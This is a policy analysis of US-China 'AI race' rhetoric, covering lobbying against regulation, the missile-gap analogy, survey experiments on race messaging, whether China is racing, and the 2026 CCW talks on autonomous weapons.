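Not all officials believe such claims. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official, who was not persuaded, later described this as a sales pitch. The argument is probably more persuasive now that people can see what AI can do.

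### The case against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the country gains more security from the lead than it loses by giving up the rules.

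He argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads in existing products don't last, but weaker evidence about the lead that advocates of racing care most about, in which the first country to automate AI research uses the results to pull further ahead. A lead of a few months might be enough to do that.

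Abiri's evidence on how rules affect companies comes mainly from environmental regulation, where reviews have found small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. If AI is similar, companies that defeat a safety law gain little speed, and the main harm is that their systems are less safe. This counts against the Regulation Sacrifice, but it also suggests that sacrificing regulation speeds up development less than critics fear. The effect on speed would be larger for rules meant to cause delay, such as requiring a company to get a licence before it trains a model.

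Technology companies used the China argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the campaign against California's SB 1047 claimed on its website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his main stated reason was that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign may have helped to delay and weaken regulation, but did not prevent it.

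Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan, with at least one supporting each proposal. Abiri documents OpenAI's argument that state AI laws could weaken both the economy and national security. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which its supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

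Politicians can also use race talk to justify what they have already decided. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model, so he was almost certainly not responding to the model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, nevertheless said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Trump's later delay of federal model review, for which he cited China, is much better evidence that race talk can affect policy.

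The argument that America must win the race can also support opposite policies. At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said there was also an opportunity to spread American technology around the world (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)). Each position suits the speaker's company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD sells chips.

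Abiri sees a similar tendency in China. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering generative AI, but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. They may have wanted economic growth and given little thought to the United States.

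The same argument can weaken safety standards inside the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers cite an arms race with China to justify looser standards for military AI than engineers apply to other dangerous technology. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that a government can race and still set safety limits. But the limit was for nuclear power and the race was in nuclear weapons, so his example is an imperfect guide to how carefully armed forces behave when they compete directly.

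### Advocates of restraint look naive

People who call for restraint have to persuade their own government that the other side might go along with it. The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which Transformer reports from an American attendee's account, and it doesn't show that any Chinese official changed a policy. But it comes from the kind of person whose influence race talk would be expected to weaken.

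In 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

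But race talk did not stop diplomacy. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, and in September Washington announced the incident channel. A leader who talks tough may find it easier to negotiate, because domestic opponents can't easily call him weak. Race talk may do the most harm to outside experts and opposition politicians, who don't have that protection.

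In the Cambridge anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, project director Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but argues that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves fewer openings for collaboration. She also thinks it sidelines middle powers such as Britain, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. That could weaken an agreement that needs other countries to host inspections or mediate. Another contributor, the entrepreneur and peer Martha Lane Fox, argues that a focus on "winning" distracts from building institutions and safeguards. Harding has industry experience as DeepMind's first global head of policy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Still, these are judgements from experience, and showing that talk of a race has these effects would need other evidence.

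### The missile gap

The best-known case of a mistaken belief feeding an arms race is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies judged, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them in service some time in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 the Soviet Union still had only 4.

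The build-up continued after officials began to learn that the Soviet Union was not ahead. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress to pay for more missile submarines and to double the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based missile. Satellite photographs had largely settled the question by that autumn. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and McNamara said in a speech that year that it would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans.

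The Soviet Union built up its missile force as well. When the two governments froze their numbers in 1972, it had about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles, counting those under construction, against 1,054 for the United States. The gap that Americans had feared in the late 1950s now existed, though the United States still had more warheads. The Soviet build-up was probably driven both by the American one and by the Soviet Union's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which left its leaders determined not to be so far behind again.

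The case shows how a claim about a rival can outlast the evidence for it. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, the Air Force wanted missiles, and companies had contracts to build them. McNamara said planners had prepared for what the Soviet Union could build because they did not know what it would build. That uncertainty would have existed without any speeches, so talk of a race does not fully explain the buildup. Khrushchev's boasts had also encouraged the overestimate of Soviet missiles. Leaders of AI companies and governments have similar reasons to exaggerate their progress today, and satellite photographs can't show what a model is capable of.

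### Alexandr Wang in 2025 and 2026

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom led to a letter about China's growing capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and had the Pentagon as a customer.

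By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer, and his public message had changed. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and said he had found it with help from the company's model Claude. In an essay on 22 November, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that AI would soon be able to automate all AI research. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him accusing the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and said that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its default path.

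Talk of a race is persuasive in large part because people believe superintelligence is inevitable. If someone is bound to build it, a country that holds back only lets another country build it first. In the assurance game, this is equivalent to assuming there is no chance that a rival will hold back. The advertisement rested partly on this belief, which the executive who paid for it challenged 22 months later by saying publicly that the outcome was still open.

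Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the general thrust of Wang's essay but objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models at once and the United States to negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang also did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg, Wang's superior, was still calling for action to slow geopolitical rivals.

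Wang replied the next day with some evidence of restraint, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his reply. Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months over safety and had signed the White House accord. Zuckerberg had also called on all companies, including Meta, to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to have AI improve itself. Delaying a launch costs a company revenue, so it is more convincing than an essay, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

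## How strong the evidence is that race talk matters

Most of the evidence that race talk speeds up AI development is testimony, or cases that could have another explanation. Experiments can give stronger evidence because researchers randomly assign who reads which message. The main experiment on talk of an AI race between the United States and China, from 2018, found a smaller effect than its headline figure suggests.

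### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. They weighted the sample to represent the adult population. They also registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result.

Every participant first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Three other groups each read one further message:

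- The nationalist message was that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead of China. It included a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message was that both countries might rush out military systems they could not control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
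- The common-humanity message had the same warning, word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also thought researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. The table's percentages come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The mean scores count each "don't know" as an average answer, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

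| Further message | Agree on investing | Mean score | Agree on cooperating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only one effect was clear. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the war-risk message reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 per cent. That figure matches the relative fall in the mean score, from 0.61 to 0.45. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6, from 13.8 to 19.8 per cent. The percentage fall in the mean also depends on how the answers are numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would give a fall from 3.61 to 3.45, which is less than 5 per cent. Zhang and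 Dafoe describe the effect better in their own summary, where they write that the warning "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect could be partly luck. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that if the message had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 1.5 per cent of the time. That would normally count as significant, but three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and a common correction for six comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.8 per cent, which this result misses. The common-humanity message shared most of its text with the war-risk one, yet it left support for investment almost unchanged. Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning, or the war-risk result may be partly chance.

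The nationalist message, which is closest to what politicians and companies say about China, did not increase support for military AI. Support was slightly lower in that group than in the control group, but the difference could easily be chance. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment more or less rules out an increase of more than a tenth of a point in the score.

This is weak evidence that race talk has no effect, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. If that opening sentence had already made people keener to invest, the nationalist message may have added little. Both statements also mentioned an arms race with China. To test the claim, some participants would have to read about AI and answer questions without any mention of a race.

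The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree. Many people evidently saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China. Among those who read the war-risk message, the correlation was −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, so the message may have made people slightly more aware of the conflict. This counts against the theory that race talk works by turning the public against cooperation, because in 2018 people could want both to race and to cooperate.

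### Newer studies

There is still little experimental work on race talk itself. Zhang and Zu come closer in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, which studies how international competition affects people's preferences for new technologies in the United States and China. They argue that past rivalries are poor guides because the United States competed with the Soviet Union geopolitically and with Japan economically, but competes with China in both ways, so security can conflict with the benefits of trade. If they are right, the Cold War is a weaker guide to how people react to talk of an AI race than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

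*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, gives a reason to doubt that warnings reliably make people more cautious. It measured support for six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more supportive. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps some of them want their own armed forces to have a dangerous technology before others do. This is only a correlation, so it does not contradict the 2018 result, but it suggests that a warning about AI could make people less cautious unless it also explains why racing makes the danger worse.

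### What the public wants

Americans generally want their country to lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent said this was extremely or very important and another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Among Republicans, 54 per cent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

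Support looks higher in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), where 37 per cent of 2,000 people rated American leadership 10 out of 10 for importance and 72 per cent gave it at least 6. But RAND surveyed people in spring 2025 and used a different scale, so comparing the two polls can't show whether support has fallen. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. It concludes that many Americans value leadership because of the technology's promise. If so, race talk would explain less of the support, but RAND inferred this from a pattern in the answers rather than from what people said about their reasons.

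The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even when told that these might let China take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The summary gives no exact percentage, so the size of the majority is unclear. A year earlier, most voters had also told the firm that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

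Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a ranking similar to Swartz's from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. The coalition wants tighter rules on AI, so its poll deserves less weight. If the China argument were as persuasive to voters as it seems to be in Washington, questions that mention China should produce majorities against regulation.

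The public does not simply accept what leaders say about the race. In May 2026 Trump spoke of America's lead over China, but a month later only 12 per cent of Americans told Pew that the United States was ahead, while 36 per cent said China was. Even among Republicans, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. People in other countries often agree. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries believed that China had overtaken the United States. Years of warnings about China may have helped create this impression, but so may the success of Chinese products such as DeepSeek's models.

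Americans already rated Chinese AI research highly in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half Chinese research. About 46 per cent put American research above average or best in the world, and 53 per cent said the same of China's. On average, respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at 48 per cent for making AI safe and about 43 per cent for banning lethal autonomous weapons. Low confidence in cooperation therefore predates the race talk of the past few years.

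### Why opinion says little about governments and companies

If race talk speeds up AI, it probably does so mainly by influencing a few hundred officials, executives and investors. Surveys of the public provide little evidence about those people, and governments often don't do what the public wants.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, show how large this gap can be. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Across all the countries, people chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. The other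 two features made about a quarter as much difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American AI policy, which emphasizes innovation, companies and national freedom of action, is the least consistent with what people want, including people in the United States. It would look different if public opinion decided it. A message could therefore influence policy without persuading the public, and persuading the public may not change policy.

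The results for China and the United States are less encouraging for an agreement. Chinese participants preferred national to international rules and Americans had no clear preference, while participants in the other five countries preferred international rules. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also too weak to be statistically significant. Support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace, which suggests that an agreement on military AI would be easier to defend in public. But the experiment did not test the effect of race talk, because it varied the rules and not the description of the rivalry.

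Public opinion can still limit what governments do. The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws matched voters' preference for regulation. Companies have less reason to follow public opinion, since a laboratory that fails to persuade the public can still keep its investors and customers.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the United States could draw China into a race it has not joined. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

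*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

China's published plans partly support this view. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mainly a plan for using AI throughout the economy and government. Its main targets are adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) that endorse AI+ and refer to seizing the commanding heights in industrial applications of AI. A government that mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI has less reason to fear that another country will build superintelligence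 first.

But the recommendations also call for exceptional measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, which China needs both to apply AI and to compete at the frontier. China could also have a secret programme that its published plans don't mention.

The AI funding that Chinese institutions have announced looks modest next to the American build-out. In early 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three. Together these come to roughly $46 billion a year, while Ferguson's estimate of AI capital spending implies an average of up to $1.8 trillion a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets two Chinese promises against everyone's possible spending, but the Chinese figures still don't look like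 an all-out national effort.

The main objection is that Chinese companies do want AGI, whatever the government's plans emphasise. DeepSeek says AGI is its aim. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective in 2025 and later that year spoke of moving beyond it to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

Chinese companies are also capable competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a more advanced one, and Anthropic attributed its cases to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, addressed the charge that Chinese companies merely copy when he submitted written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. He considered the distillation campaigns serious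 but thought they could not fully explain how Chinese laboratories had built world-class models, because distillation can improve a model only so far.

The rivalry over chips is also real. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, and China is funding substitutes. There are some signs of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues find lacking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A travel warning is much milder than the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, but it suggests that the Chinese government thinks what these people know is worth protecting.

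The chip restrictions also make China's restraint hard to interpret, because Rendall and colleagues' evidence fits a China that is either unwilling to race or currently unable to. A country that can't get enough advanced chips may concentrate on applications because it has to, and its government might play down the race to avoid provoking tighter controls.

There is little public evidence that Beijing is directing an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first, so on balance it is reasonable to call that claim "fiction". The word is too strong for the broader competition between the two countries.

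This conclusion would not sway some advocates of racing much, because they want a lead whether or not China is racing yet. Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, since the United States could give up part of it to allow more time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. His plan also becomes harder if race talk provokes China into moving faster, because a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work.

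### Whether talk drives the race or follows it

Leaders may talk about a race because there is one. *Mainframes*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition, including phrases such as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". It treats such language as an indicator of public and elite opinion. On this view, race talk grows because rivalry is growing, and leaders would change little else by changing their language.

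Better AI could also cause both race talk and the race itself, as may have happened with the Pentagon's AI budget after ChatGPT. Spending and race talk would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

The Biden and Trump administrations both used race talk but had quite different AI policies, so the talk can't explain the difference. Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked, had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Yet in his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America and not China must lead the world in AI, though he also warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Abiri cites this speech and a Senate hearing that May, where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

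What officials believe may matter more than what they say in public. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recalled that, whatever Biden's senior officials said publicly, every background conversation with them came back to China. If that account is right, the officials publicly understated how much the rivalry influenced policy, and softer speeches would not have slowed them down. But years of lobbying could have produced their private belief, so race talk may still have influenced policy.

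Ó hÉigeartaigh's own argument suggests a limit on how much race talk matters. If the real race to AGI is between American companies, each would still fear losing customers, investors and staff to the others even if no politician mentioned China. Race talk would then matter mostly because it removes constraints such as regulation. An agreement that only made leaders speak more carefully would leave the commercial race largely unchanged.

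A better experiment than the one in 2018 would include a group that read nothing about a race. It would also need to be larger, with roughly 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a point on the 2018 scale. Testing officials or laboratory staff in both countries would be more informative still, but they are much harder to recruit, and an experiment could not easily reproduce the years of speeches and briefings they have already heard.

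Companies' behaviour might show whether they are really racing China. Suppose a laboratory shortened its safety testing after an American rival released a strong model, but not after a Chinese company released an equally strong one. Its main motive would probably be commercial, even if its executives talked about China. If only Chinese releases had this effect, national rivalry would look more important. Laboratories know how long they tested each model, and outside evaluators could collect the dates without seeing anything commercially sensitive.

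China's response to more chips would help show whether it is unwilling or unable to race. If Chinese companies used additional H200s mostly to serve customers, that would support Rendall and colleagues' view. If they used them mostly for much larger training runs, the shortage probably caused the earlier restraint. But this would only show what the companies wanted, and the government might want something else.

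To learn whether American talk changes Chinese decisions, researchers would need records of what Chinese leaders thought before and after particular speeches, ideally speeches that weren't accompanied by new export controls or budgets. Historians of the missile gap eventually got the intelligence estimates and missile counts. Comparable Chinese records on AI are unlikely to become public soon, so for now the best evidence may come from Chinese officials and advisers who can say privately which American words or actions changed their minds.

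## What the existing disarmament forums have produced on AI weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, years before most of them paid much attention to frontier AI. These talks are the best test so far of what existing arms control institutions can do about AI. They have not yet created any new legal obligation, but they have produced an agreed description of the weapons, a list of elements for a possible agreement and, in November 2026, a decision to continue for two more years.

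### From informal talks to a draft

A CCW rule on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the first steps toward one. In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019.

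In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a September 2026 meeting at which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the work. The group had met formally for only ten days a year, although the chair also held many informal consultations.

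The consensus rule, which lets any of the 128 parties block a decision, helps keep the main military powers in the negotiations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a protocol that they accepted would cover the armed forces that matter most. But any of them can refuse to agree unless the text is changed. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners accuse some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress.

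Unrelated disputes can also delay the work. The parties' 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, whose *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* and later issues record the talks. Before the 2026 conference, Russia fought over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Members then disagreed about procedure at the conference, so it failed to review how they were carrying out the existing protocols.

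### Which weapons count

A broad definition of autonomous weapons could cover missile defences many countries already own, while a narrow one could leave out nearly everything armies plan to buy. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

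On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the definition in the final version depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. On this reading, a drone with an autonomous attack mode would count even if its maker expected operators to fly it by remote control most of the time.

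Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on who picks the targets. If soldiers identify a particular column of tanks and launch a weapon at it, the weapon can fall outside the definition, because people have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they instead set the weapon to attack any tank it finds in an area, it falls inside the definition, because the weapon selects which tanks to hit.

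The capability test prevents states from avoiding the rules by declaring a harmless purpose. But it is hard for outsiders to apply, since a software update could give a drone the capability without changing its appearance. The agreed wording is also provisional. The chair called it a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not settle any future definition.

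### Prohibiting some systems and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, also wants to ban systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The French delegation said in September that the group's elements kept this division.

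In den Bosch listed what the elements contain besides the definition:

- An affirmation that international humanitarian law applies, along with its prohibitions. This law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions in attack.
- A requirement for control and human judgment so that users comply with the law.
- Measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand how it works and what effects to expect.
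- Measures on responsibility and accountability.

His summary does not mention a ban on weapons that target people. If the prohibitions only repeat existing law, they ban nothing that an army could lawfully use before. Turkey insisted on that reading, stating that "must" in the text referred only to obligations states already had. This was one state's interpretation, but the elements are not binding, so Turkey gave up nothing by accepting them.

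The parties had long disagreed over the wording on human control. The United States had objected to treating "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a single standard, arguing that existing law did not require it and that states interpreted it differently. The final text describes control and human judgment as related concepts, and American diplomats praised those paragraphs. But Italy said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey said the text did not require constant direct control. Under those interpretations, a commander who chose only the area and hours in which a drone could search for and attack targets might claim to meet the requirement.

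The delegations also left some technical problems unsolved. France wanted more work on testing, on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission settings, and on legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also listed modifications as an unresolved issue. A weapon that has passed review may behave quite differently after a software update, so this gap matters more for AI weapons than it did for older ones.

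### Where the main parties stand

Most of the positions in the table come from the September meeting. Excélsior reports China's condition for a treaty and the timetable the United States proposed in early October.

| Party | View of new binding rules | What it sought from the November conference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | A five-year process towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | More discussion, only within the CCW |
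| China | In favour "when conditions have matured" | A mandate that everyone could accept |
| India | Rules must not hamper research or stigmatise the technology | Enough time for further deliberation |
| United Kingdom | Took no position in its statement | A mandate that preserved consensus |
| France | Open to negotiations | A mandate to negotiate, or another that everyone could accept |
| Austria and Switzerland | In favour | A mandate to negotiate |

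Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm from war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States is less negative about the talks themselves. It asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical problems, which would give the parties more time to discuss details but also delay a decision.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position a calculated ambiguity. While the United States and Russia refuse to negotiate, China can support a treaty in principle without having to accept a particular text or show what it is willing to give up.

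More states now support negotiations, though the supporters are not more powerful. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the November conference.

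### The result of the Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who asked the parties to move towards negotiating a binding instrument (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

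Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would have two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Unlike a mandate to negotiate a protocol, this one does not commit the parties to work towards a treaty, so the two years of work could end in a declaration.

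The timetable is closer to the one year the campaigners had asked for than to the five the United States had wanted. The opponents gave up almost nothing on legal force. Unless the parties change their practice, they will also decide by consensus in 2028, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, also welcomed it in a press release (reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (quoted in Anews). Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, described the result as "pushing the can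 down the road".

The new mandate is some progress, because it is to produce the instrument itself rather than only elements of one. But the parties took about 12 years to get this far. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

### What a vote at the United Nations can do

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

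Such resolutions remain non-binding even after the full General Assembly confirms them, usually in December. They can request reports or consultations and show how isolated the opponents are, but isolation has not changed the opponents' minds on this issue. In 2023, 164 states, including the United States, voted for the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons. That resolution called for less, so the votes are not fully comparable, but support has not grown since, and the United States has switched its vote from yes to no.

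Support also falls when states have to promise more. The general call received 163 votes, about 100 states supported binding rules in Geneva, and in August Stop Killer Robots counted only about 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing text.

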